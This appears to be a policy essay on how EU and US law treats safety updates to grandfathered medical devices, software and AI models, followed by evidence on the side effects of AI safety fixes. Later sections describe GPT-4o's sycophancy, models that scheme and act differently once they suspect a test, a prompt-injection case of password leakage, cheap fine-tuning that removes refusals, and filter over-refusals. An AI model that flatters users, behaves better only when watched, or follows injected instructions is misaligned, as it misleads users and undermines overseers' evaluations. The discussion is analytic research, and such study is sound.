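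A plan does not cover a new intended use, such as finding tumours, or a modification the maker did not describe. FDA will usually need to review changes to the plan itself too. Congress also required that the device be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker can't win clearance for a faulty device by promising to fix it later. A company that wants clearance for a similar device must compare it with the version FDA reviewed, not with one the maker later produced under the plan, so that the baseline doesn't shift from one product to the next.

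Like a plantwide emissions cap, a plan holds safety fixes and performance upgrades to the same conditions. An undated count in Medtech Insight's *Commenting On the EU MDR Proposal* found around 107 US devices authorised with such plans. Their main weakness is that the maker must foresee the change. If the program turned out to miss bleeding in patients with a metal implant, a plan that covered only retraining on new scanners would not help.

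### EU devices sold under older certificates

The EU's Medical Device Regulation replaced two older directives on May 26, 2021. Many manufacturers could not get new certificates in time, so the EU let them keep selling "legacy devices", which have certificates issued under the old directives. The exemption lasts until the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and many implants, and until the end of 2028 for most others. The device must still comply with the old directives, and the manufacturer must not significantly change its design or intended purpose.

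Despite the exemption, legacy devices already have to follow the new rules on reporting incidents and monitoring products after sale. This fits Shavell's argument for exempting equipment but not recurring duties.

OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3* (2026) explains that a device with a significant change needs full certification under the new regulation before the maker can sell it. The maker can't get a new or amended certificate under the old directives. US aviation law is less strict, because the unaffected parts of a changed aircraft keep their old standards.

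The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of representatives of the EU's member states, has explained which changes count as significant. Under its *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (MDCG 2020-3 Rev.1, 2023), the maker must justify its view that a change is not significant and keep the evidence for the authorities. If in doubt, it should ask its notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices. The notified body can confirm in writing that the old certificate remains valid.

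The guidance contains a safety exclusion for corrective actions, which are steps to remove the cause of an actual or potential fault or other "undesirable situation". The maker proposes the action, and the national authority in the country where the maker or its EU representative is based must assess and accept it. The change then generally counts as non-significant, even if it alters the device's design or intended purpose. The maker must still submit the change to its notified body under their usual arrangements, as the authority's acceptance does not replace that body's role.

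Whether a device keeps its exemption can depend on whether the authority accepts a change as a corrective action. The guidance lists adding an alarm system as an example of a significant change. Suppose a legacy infusion pump can't warn nurses of a blocked tube, and patients have missed doses as a result. If the maker adds an alarm on its own initiative, the pump probably loses its legacy status, but it keeps that status if the national authority accepts the alarm as a corrective action. This process falls between the Clean Air Act exclusions and an airworthiness directive, because the maker designs the fix but an authority has to agree that it is an acceptable response to a safety problem. That agreement is the main safeguard against abuse, since almost any shortcoming could be called undesirable.

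Some software changes do not need acceptance as corrective actions, as long as they do not worsen the balance of risks and benefits.

| Usually not significant | Significant |
|---|---|
| A bug fix that restores the original specification | An algorithm change that affects the control of the device and may alter diagnosis or treatment |
| A security update | A new medical function that may alter diagnosis or treatment |
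| An update to a standard operating system | A new operating system version that requires changes to the device's own software |
| Switching off a feature that does not interact with others | Replacing a user's input with automatic control |

A maker can also withdraw a risky use or exclude a group of patients without ending the exemption, but adding a use or a group counts as a significant change. As with US drug labels, changes that add caution are easier to make than changes that widen use.

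The guidance is less clear about algorithms. Its flowchart classifies any change to an algorithm as significant, while its text lists a change as non-significant if it affects how the device is controlled but not the diagnosis or treatment. Many bug fixes alter an algorithm, so a maker who relied on the flowchart alone might needlessly leave a fault in place.

Its legal basis is also fairly weak. The exception for corrective actions comes from guidance that is not legally binding, while the regulation itself forbids significant changes and has no such exception. It is more likely to survive a challenge than EPA's exclusion was, because "significant" leaves more room for interpretation than the Clean Air Act's "any physical change". Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle whether the exception is lawful.

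### The pending EU reform

The EU has not yet changed these rules. The European Commission proposed reforming the EU's device laws in December 2025, and the European Parliament's health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026. The member states must also agree. The Commission expected adoption in the second quarter of 2027, with most changes applying six months after the law takes effect, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025).

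The proposal would make notified bodies sort changes to certified devices into those needing no advance notice, those needing notice but not approval, and those that must wait for approval. This resembles the American system for drugs. A notified body and a maker could also agree on a change control plan, which Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* links to the long debate over AI-enabled devices. Baker McKenzie warns that makers would not benefit immediately, because notified bodies would first have to rewrite their procedures and contracts.

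The European Commission estimates that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year, but it did not carry out a formal impact assessment. Companies sent 199 of the 427 valid responses to its call for evidence, and consumer organisations sent one. These figures are good evidence that manufacturers find the present rules expensive, but they are of little use for judging how patients would fare if more changes went ahead without approval.

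For legacy devices, the most important proposal concerns "orphan" devices, which treat or diagnose conditions affecting no more than 12,000 people a year in the EU. If an expert panel confirmed that a legacy device met this definition, its maker could keep selling it after the 2027 and 2028 deadlines. *Extensive Proposal to Amend Medical Device Regulations*, from Finland's technology industry association Teknologiateollisuus, notes that the maker would still have to avoid significant changes. When an exemption ends in two years, the maker of a faulty device has little reason to delay a repair for long, because it will soon need a new certificate anyway. Without a deadline, the maker could put off the repair indefinitely, so the exclusion for corrective actions would matter much more.

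## Updates to exempt software and AI systems in EU law

The EU's safety exclusion for older medical devices rests only on official guidance. The EU's main law on software security, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), has a firmer exclusion because the legislature set it out in the law's preamble. The regulation, usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. It exempts products already on the market from most of its requirements until someone substantially modifies them, and ordinary security updates do not count as substantial modifications. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same trigger for high-risk AI systems but has no express exclusion for safety updates.

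### How old software stays exempt

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from December 11, 2027. From then on, manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks, meet a list of essential requirements and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets EU rules. They must also handle vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years.

Article 69(2), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 69 Transitional provisions*, exempts products that reached the market before that date unless they undergo a "substantial modification" on or after it. A substantial modification is a change that affects the product's compliance with the essential requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the product was assessed.

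The exemption works differently for hardware and software. Each physical device has its own date, so a router built in 2028 to a 2025 design is not exempt. Its manufacturer may not have to redesign it, though, if a new risk assessment shows that the existing protections are good enough. Aviation law, by contrast, lets a manufacturer keep building aircraft to an old design under the old standards.

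A program has a single date, the day the manufacturer first offers the finished version for sale or use in the EU. SKW Schwarz's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official guidance, gives the example of version 1.0.0, first offered on January 1, 2028. Copies downloaded months later have the same date, and so does version 1.0.1, unless its changes are substantial. By the same rule, a program first sold in November 2027 could gain new customers for years and remain exempt.

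Shavell's argument partly supports this rule, because rewriting a program costs about the same whether a hundred people use it or a million. But the harm a flaw can do grows with the number of users, so the case for the exemption weakens as a program becomes more popular. The guidance does limit what one exemption covers, since versions for different operating systems, or packages with different features, can count as separate products with their own dates.

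Whether the Act covers an AI product depends largely on how people use it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act generally doesn't cover remote software that people reach only through a browser, but it does cover an app that they install on a phone. If the app can't work without software on the manufacturer's own servers, that software is part of the product too. The Act could therefore cover the model behind a chatbot's phone app, even though it normally wouldn't cover the chatbot's website.

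### Reporting duties for exempt products

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to tell national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and about severe incidents that affect a product's security. These reporting duties also cover products exempt from the rest of the Act and continue after the support period ends, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains.

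| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

Manufacturers must report a vulnerability only once attackers are exploiting it. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), from a security consultancy, notes that even published instructions for an attack do not require a report until someone uses them. The 24 hours begin when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer reasonable certainty that attackers are exploiting the flaw in its own product. The reporting platform does not record that moment, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026,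 the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so manufacturers need to keep their own evidence of it.

Shavell's argument supports applying these recurring duties to old products. But under the Act, the manufacturer of an exempt product can report an attack and leave the flaw in place, because the duty to fix vulnerabilities is one of the requirements from which the product is exempt. Customers may still insist on a repair, and other laws may require one. The exclusion for security updates lets the manufacturer repair the flaw without losing the exemption, which matters more because the Act does not require the repair.

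Manufacturers also do not have to report a vulnerability if they knew before September 11, 2026 that attackers were exploiting it, so officials may never learn about some of the flaws that have been doing harm the longest.

### Which updates leave the exemption intact

Under recital 39 of the European Union regulation, a security update designed to reduce a product's cybersecurity risk is not a substantial modification if it leaves the product's intended purpose unchanged. The update can change how the product works or performs if it does so only to reduce that risk. For example, the manufacturer of a security camera could add a delay after each failed login to stop attackers from guessing passwords quickly.

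EU courts use recitals, which are part of a law's preamble, to interpret its articles but not to override them. Here the two fit together fairly well, since Article 3(30) covers changes that affect compliance and recital 39 explains that an ordinary security update is not one of them. EPA lost its case in 2005 partly because it could find no clear sign that Congress had wanted an exclusion, whereas a manufacturer defending a security patch in the EU could point to recital 39, which the legislature adopted with the rest of the law.

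The European Commission published guidance on the Act on July 27, 2026, which runs to 84 pages and contains 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts. It is not binding, but national authorities will probably follow it. Manufacturers have to judge each software update by its effect on cybersecurity risk and on the product's intended purpose. The guidance suggests four questions about risk:

- Does the update create a new route for an attack, such as an extra interface or a dependence on another company's service?
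- Does it make a new kind of attack possible?
- Does it make a known attack more likely, for example by reducing the skill an attacker needs?
- Does it make a known attack more damaging, or harder to detect and contain?

A system can keep its exemption after a large security update but lose it after a small convenience feature is added, so the size of an update does not determine whether the exemption continues. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gave examples of updates that preserve the exemption and updates that end it.

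| Not a substantial modification | Substantial modification |
|---|---|
| A security update corrects a failure to check input properly | A "remember me" option stores login tokens that attackers could steal |
| A security update tightens firewall rules or makes an existing two-step login compulsory | A diagnostics feature exports sensitive logs without encryption |
| A messaging app adds group chat, which its original risk assessment covered | An app for organising email starts to profile its users and decide which messages they see |
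| A factory monitoring system switches on automatic controls that its original risk assessment covered | A dashboard that only displayed data from machines gains the power to control them |

The final guidance kept at least three of these examples. SKW Schwarz describes the dashboard, and the technology consultancy Star describes the login option and the input check.

Similar upgrades let the factory system and the dashboard control machines that they previously only monitored. The upgrades are treated differently because the factory system's manufacturer had assessed the risks of automatic control at the start and built in safeguards, such as a way for an operator to take over. The original risk assessment therefore works rather like the change control plans that the FDA authorises for medical devices. But the FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer can use it, while many manufacturers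 under the Cyber Resilience Act can assess their own products.

Every later update is also compared with the original risk assessment, which helps detect gradual change. But an exempt product may have no such assessment, because the Act did not require one when the product went on sale.

The March draft put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, who had to be able to show the authorities, on request, that later updates were not substantial. It recommended a risk assessment as the easiest way to show this. A manufacturer with an exempt product therefore has a good reason to write one before December 2027, and perhaps to include every feature it might want to add. A bare list of features should not be enough, since the examples also require the manufacturer to have assessed the risks and prepared safeguards. But an official reading the document five years later may find it hard to tell how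 serious that work was.

Manufacturers also have an incentive to add risky features before December 11, 2027, because only modifications made on or after that date can end the exemption.

### Security updates that count as substantial modifications

In its final guidance, the Commission amended one paragraph of the draft to explain when a security update can end an exemption. According to Addleshaw Goddard, this may happen if the update takes the product's intended purpose beyond what the manufacturer originally foresaw, or if it introduces "new or increased cybersecurity risks" that the original risk assessment did not cover. Examples include updates that substantially change where data goes or add an interface that outsiders can reach.

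The March draft illustrated the point with two encryption programs. The first encrypts files on the user's own computer. After discovering a flaw, the manufacturer issues an update that removes this function and sends every file to the manufacturer's servers for encryption. The draft treated this as a substantial modification, which seems right, because many people would have chosen the program to keep their files on their own computers.

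The second program encrypts messages between parts of a product with a method that turns out to be weak. The manufacturer replaces it with one that relies on another company to manage the keys. The draft treated this change as substantial too, because the product now depends on an outside service that the original assessment did not consider. This case is harder, since the new method may be much safer overall.

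Suppose the weak encryption exposes customers to expected losses of €10 million a year. The new method cuts these to €1 million, but the risk of a break-in at the outside company adds €0.5 million.

before: €10 million

after: €1 million + €0.5 million = €1.5 million

The expected loss has fallen by 85%. Under recital 39, the update looks like an ordinary security update, because it was designed to reduce risk and has done so. Under the guidance, the €0.5 million is a new risk that nobody foresaw, so the update may end the exemption. Under EPA's 2002 exclusion, this collateral effect would have been weighed against the benefit, but the amended paragraph does not mention weighing.

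There is a case for the stricter approach, because the manufacturer estimates both the benefit and the new risk and has an interest in understating the risk. A new dependence on an outside company also deserves independent review, since a break-in there could affect many products at once. But if the approach makes a manufacturer hesitate, its customers keep the weak encryption in the meantime. The guidance would be better if it distinguished a new risk that outweighs the benefit from one that is small by comparison.

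### Security updates combined with new features

The rule on bundling is clearer. Under recital 39, it makes no difference whether a manufacturer ships a new feature separately or with a security update. If the "remember me" option is a substantial modification when shipped alone, it is still one when shipped with a fix for a serious flaw.

A security update can also include harmless additions. New icons or another menu language would not generally count as a substantial modification, so the manufacturer can add them to a release that fixes a vulnerability. The FDA's exclusion for cybersecurity changes to medical devices is narrower, because it covers only changes made solely to strengthen security.

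The manufacturer of an exempt product therefore gains nothing by attaching a risky feature to a patch. It has a reason to release the patch first, which also gets it to users sooner. For products the Act fully covers, manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. That requirement doesn't apply to exempt products, so a manufacturer could still offer the patch only as part of a larger upgrade. Some users would then have to accept features they don't want or keep the flaw.

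These rules would help with only some of the safety patches AI developers release. Suppose an AI assistant reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends the user's passwords to a stranger. A patch that trains the assistant to ignore such instructions reduces a cybersecurity risk, so recital 39 could cover it. Refusal training that stops the assistant from explaining how to make a poison addresses a different kind of harm, so recital 39 gives it no special protection. It usually would not need any, because it would neither change the product's purpose nor make the product easier to attack.

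### How much of an old product must comply

A substantially modified product counts as new, and whoever modified it takes on the duties of a manufacturer. The March draft would have made it expensive to substantially modify older products, because the manufacturer would have had to comply with the Act "in its entirety" before releasing the modified version. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, objected that a security update to an old product could bring the whole product under the Act.

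The Commission changed its position in the final guidance. The coalition reports that, for products sold before the Act applies, only the substantially modified part has to comply. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, likewise finds that the entire product does not have to comply. IBF Solutions' *Cyber Resilience Act*, written for machinery manufacturers, adds the condition that the change must not harm the security of the whole product, and Star describes the rule the same way.

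With that condition, the rule resembles the FAA's approach to changed aircraft, which applies current standards to a significant change and the areas it affects. The second encryption program would need a compliant key management system, but the manufacturer would not have to bring unrelated functions up to the new standard.

The draft treated physical repairs similarly. In one example, a manufacturer sells an industrial controller in 2026, and its communication chip fails in 2028. If the replacement is identical to the original, neither the chip nor the controller has to meet the Act's requirements. If the manufacturer no longer makes that chip and supplies a newer design, the new chip must comply, but the controller stays exempt as long as its purpose and risk profile have not changed.

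Limiting compliance to the modified part of an old product has a weaker legal basis than the security-update exclusion. Article 69(2) subjects "those products" to the Act after a substantial modification, and does not mention parts of products. A court could find the Commission's reading too generous. Until one rules, a cautious manufacturer may worry that a large repair could require the whole product to comply with the Act.

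A substantial modification does not automatically restart the support period. The manufacturer must consider whether the change affects how long people are likely to use the product. For example, a new feature that does not extend the life of the hardware would usually leave the end date unchanged.

### The trigger for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act, which the EU adopted a few months before the Cyber Resilience Act, has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems include many used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or assist the police. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks.

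Under Article 3(23), a change to an AI system is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. First, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment. Second, the change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose for which it was assessed. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that has already passed an assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not require a new assessment.

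Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply is exempt from most of the Act unless its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, a significant change is essentially the same as a substantial modification. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Developers therefore have longer to put exempt systems on the market.

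The exemption has two limits. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI apply to old systems as well as new ones. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must also comply by August 2, 2030, even if nobody changes them, though a private company's exempt system has no such deadline.

The Act does not expressly exempt safety updates, so their treatment depends largely on the word "affects". Read literally, the word covers improvements as well as deterioration. If a provider makes a system more accurate, and accuracy is one of the requirements, the change has affected compliance. The preamble gives some support to this reading. It lists a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance, without considering whether the new version is better. There is also a practical reason to read the word literally, which is that an assessment describes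 a particular system, and a large enough change makes the description out of date even if the provider meant well.

The narrower reading, under which only changes that threaten compliance count, seems more convincing. The Act requires the provider of a noncompliant system to correct it immediately, and it would be strange to then treat every successful correction as creating a new product. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules, quoted in the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, treats a changed product as new when the type of hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased, and a repair that only reduces risk does neither. The legislature also excluded ordinary security updates when it explained almost the same phrase in recital 39 of the Cyber Resilience Act.

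A provider could answer that the AI Act has no equivalent of recital 39, and that a court should not supply one. This argument is not very strong, because the AI Act came first and its drafters were not rejecting existing language. But it leaves enough doubt to influence a company deciding whether to make an expensive repair.

Suppose a recruitment company has an exempt system for ranking job applications, and discovers that it gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. The company could retrain the system on better data. That would probably affect how well the system meets the Act's requirements on data and accuracy, and officials might regard it as a significant change in design. If they did, the company would have to meet the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Alternatively, it could add a small program that adjusts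 the scores afterwards. This might be less effective, but it would be easier to present as something other than a design change, so the rule could lead the company to choose it.

The exception for planned changes helps little here. An exempt system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, in which case the provider would have had no document in which to plan the repair. It is also hard to say how a change "affects" compliance with requirements that the system never had to meet. The definition works reasonably well for assessed systems but poorly for exempt ones.

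Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act also exempts old high-risk systems from its duty to report serious incidents. Other laws may require a report, for example when a fault exposes personal data, but under the AI Act alone the recruitment company could discover the bias and leave it in place without reporting it.

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply the Act's rules on substantial modification. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by stating in them that a repair does not affect compliance merely by improving it. Like the guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the guidelines would not bind the courts.

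### A fixed deadline for general-purpose models

For older general-purpose models, Article 111(3) instead sets a fixed deadline. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 must comply by August 2, 2027, whatever changes they make in the meantime. Neither patching a safety fault nor leaving it in place changes when the exemption ends, so providers don't need a safety exclusion and have no reason to label an upgrade as a repair.

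The deadline may lead a company to withdraw an old model that is still useful if compliance would be too expensive. The Commission reduced this problem in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them, or make them unlearn material, where this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify what they have not done. This approach follows Shavell's reasoning fairly closely.

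Under the same guidelines, anything the original provider does to a model after its main pretraining run begins is part of the same model's lifecycle. A model from 2024 therefore keeps its original date after fifty safety patches, and perhaps after a considerable upgrade too. This rule would be generous if the exemption ended only on a trigger like the one for high-risk systems, but the deadline is fixed, so an upgraded model can benefit only until August 2027.

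When another company modifies the model, the guidelines use computing power as a rough test of whether that company becomes the provider of a new model. It generally does if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original training took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A company that uses 10^22 operations for refusal training uses one two-thousandth of that amount, so it can make the model safer without taking on the duties of a provider.

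This test is easy to apply, but it does not account for what the modification does. A company that used the same 10^22 operations to remove the model's refusals would also remain far below the threshold. Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much a model's general abilities may have grown, but it is a poor guide to whether its safeguards still work.

In proposals published in June 2026, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, listed unlearning and altered safeguards among the changes that may affect risk. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model, such as how to make a weapon, so developers often use it as a safety measure. Listing it is sensible because a developer can intend a change to make a model safer and be wrong about the result. But if every item on the list led to a full review, developers would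 have a reason to put off some of the repairs that regulators most want. A lighter response, such as requiring developers to test the changed model and record the results, would give officials useful evidence and cost the developer much less.

California's 2025 law on frontier models requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, so a developer may be unsure whether a large safety update qualifies. This uncertainty matters less than it would under the Clean Air Act, because a developer in doubt can publish the report and release the update on the same day.

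## What safety fixes do to an AI model

A developer can fix a fault by changing the software around a model, by training the model further, or by finding and altering the internal workings linked to the fault. The measured side effects range from almost nothing to the loss of about half a model's score on reasoning tests.

### Changes outside the weights

The quickest fix is usually a new system prompt. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily, which is called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

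A change to the system prompt is also the easiest fix to reverse, because deleting the new instructions restores the old behaviour. But the fault remains in the model, and a long conversation or an unusual request may bring it out again. The new instructions apply to every conversation, so if a developer tells the model never to discuss doses of a dangerous drug, a nurse checking a prescription gets the same refusal as someone planning to misuse the drug.

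An output filter can withhold a correct answer, but it can't make the model worse at finding one. Its main drawback is false refusals, and even an accurate filter can produce many of them because dangerous requests are rare. If a model receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them dangerous, a filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will block 950 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones each day.

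dangerous requests blocked: 1,000 × 95% = 950

harmless requests blocked: 9,999,000 × 0.5% ≈ 50,000

About 98% of the blocked requests are harmless. The developer could loosen the filter so that it blocks only 0.1% of harmless requests and 80% of dangerous ones. False refusals would fall to about 10,000 a day, but 200 dangerous requests would get through instead of 50. Chemists, nurses and security researchers would probably get most of the false refusals, because their ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones.

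A developer can estimate the size of this drawback in advance by running the filter on past requests without letting it block anything. The developer can also switch the filter off without changing the model. Because filters and system prompts are separate from the model, they offer little protection once its weights are downloadable, since anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

### Refusal training and reasoning ability

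In refusal training, the developer pairs harmful requests with suitable refusals and adjusts the model's weights until it tends to refuse such requests. Adjusting the weights can also affect how well the model reasons.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of safety training on three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All three were derived from Qwen-32B-instruct. The researchers used two sets of safety examples, training each model on 1,000 examples and going through them five times. Each example in the DirectRefusal set contained a short stock thought followed by a refusal, while those in the SafeChain set reasoned at length about the request. The researchers then asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and tested its reasoning on mathematics and advanced science.

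The full results for one of the models, s1.1-32B, show how much the choice of examples matters.

| Version of the model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

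Training with DirectRefusal took about ten minutes on eight processors and almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than its parent. Its stock thoughts may have taught the model to stop thinking early on every subject. SafeChain harmed reasoning much less but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

Whether the SafeChain version counts as safer depends on the baseline. It gives half as many harmful answers as the model just before the patch, but nearly twice as many as the parent, because the earlier reasoning training had more than tripled the number of harmful answers. A company that released the upgrade and then the patch could truthfully describe the patch as a large safety improvement, even though users would have a less safe model than they started with.

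SafeChain gave different results on the other two models, even though they had a common parent. It lowered DeepSeek32B's science test score by only one percentage point, while harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loss was small because the SafeChain examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled DeepSeek32B's own reasoning. On LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the score on the same test by eight points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

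These experiments used a simplified training process with one group of settings, so they don't establish that every developer must pay this price. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as any fall in reasoning performance from the model just before safety training:

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

By this measure, s1.1-32B lost 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. *SAVeR²* proposes to reduce this loss by first teaching the model to reason about safety, then training it on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a computer can check. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other approaches, including one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while the rest change. A developer who uses such methods may avoid most of the loss, but has to measure the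 model's performance to know.

A developer can easily reverse refusal training by restoring a saved copy of the old weights. Later training can also easily weaken refusals by accident, as the reasoning training in the experiment did, badly. A developer who patches a model and later upgrades it therefore needs to test the patch again.

### Narrow training that spreads

Training a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure computer code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that this could make a model give harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The affected models could still refuse direct requests for harmful things, so a test of only such requests might have missed the problem.

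Other researchers later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in three model families, and a tiny add-on to the weights was enough to cause it. The EU's test based on computing power would not flag a change that small.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal state before the training partly predicted which answers would get worse. They also found that the training shifted the model's internal state in similar ways on the training material and on the unrelated test questions, which may partly explain why the effect spreads.

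These experiments used harmful training material, so they are weak evidence that refusal training makes models hostile. They are better evidence that a fix can change a model's behaviour outside the subject it addresses. The risk is greatest when a fix involves bad examples. For instance, a developer might use insecure code to teach a model to recognise vulnerabilities. Unlearning may also need care, since a 2026 study linked it to emergent misalignment.

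### An ordinary update that made GPT-4o worse

OpenAI made the GPT-4o update through the same kind of further training as a safety patch, though the update was not one. The company had already released five major updates to the model since May 2024. This one combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of memory, recent information and users' feedback. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

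One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new reward favoured agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release liked it. Neither result was much use, because the standard tests did not measure sycophancy and users' approval was part of what had caused it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the other results were good. It finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

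OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release. Both steps are sensible, but the next fault may be one nobody has written a test for. The update also shows a weakness in approving small changes one at a time. The harm seems to have come from the combination, so an official who examined each change in the update separately might have approved them all.

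### Training a model not to scheme

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to pursue goals while hiding them from the people in charge, which is known as scheming. In tests afterwards, the models took fewer covert actions, such as withholding information from a user, but were more likely to mention that they might be in a test.

This makes the improvement hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which reviews the evidence, reports that reasoning about being tested in itself reduced covert actions. Some of the measured gain may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. To see how large the error could be, suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of tasks when it believes they are real and in 5% when it suspects a test. Training raises the share of tests it recognises from 20% to 80% and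 changes nothing else.

before: 20% × 5% + 80% × 20% = 17%

after: 80% × 5% + 20% × 20% = 8%

If training only taught a model to recognize tests, measured covert actions could fall by more than half while its behavior in real use stayed the same. The actual anti-scheming training probably both reduced covert actions and made the model more aware of being tested, and the researchers' own experiments suggest that this awareness explains only part of the gain. Awareness also rose sharply after training meant only to improve a model's abilities, so a developer can't get rid of the problem just by avoiding anti-scheming training.

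### Fixes guided by a model's internal workings

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that the further the activations lie along the direction for sycophancy, the more sycophantic the answer tends to be. To find the direction, researchers compare activations from answers that show the trait with activations from answers that don't:

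v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The 2025 paper *Persona Vectors* called such directions for character traits "persona vectors". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can use the direction to monitor a model or to change it in several ways:

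- Steering subtracts a multiple of v from the activations while the model is running. The developer can stop at any time, and the model returns to normal.
- Ablation removes the whole component along the direction. The developer can do this while the model is running or build it permanently into the weights.
- Preventative steering adds v during fine-tuning and takes it away afterwards. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training has less reason to build it into the weights.
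- Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the direction, or a group of related directions, during fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn its task without using that concept.

Ablation removes a direction from a layer's activations. If h is the list of activations and d is the direction scaled to a length of 1, the new activations are h − (d · h)d. For example, if a layer has only two activations, h = (2, 6), and the direction for sycophancy is d = (0.6, 0.8), then d · h = 6 and the new activations are (−1.6, 1.2).

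d · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6

new activations = (2, 6) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

The new activations have no component along the sycophancy direction, since 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. But the second activation has dropped from 6 to 1.2, and if it also represents politeness, the model may have become ruder. Real layers have thousands of activations, so traits have more room to lie in separate directions, but they can still overlap.

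### Side effects of steering

This kind of overlap is a poor guide to what steering will do. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered about 50 behaviours in each of three small models and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 4. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical change was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, though a few changes on one model exceeded a full point. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects were not just noise.

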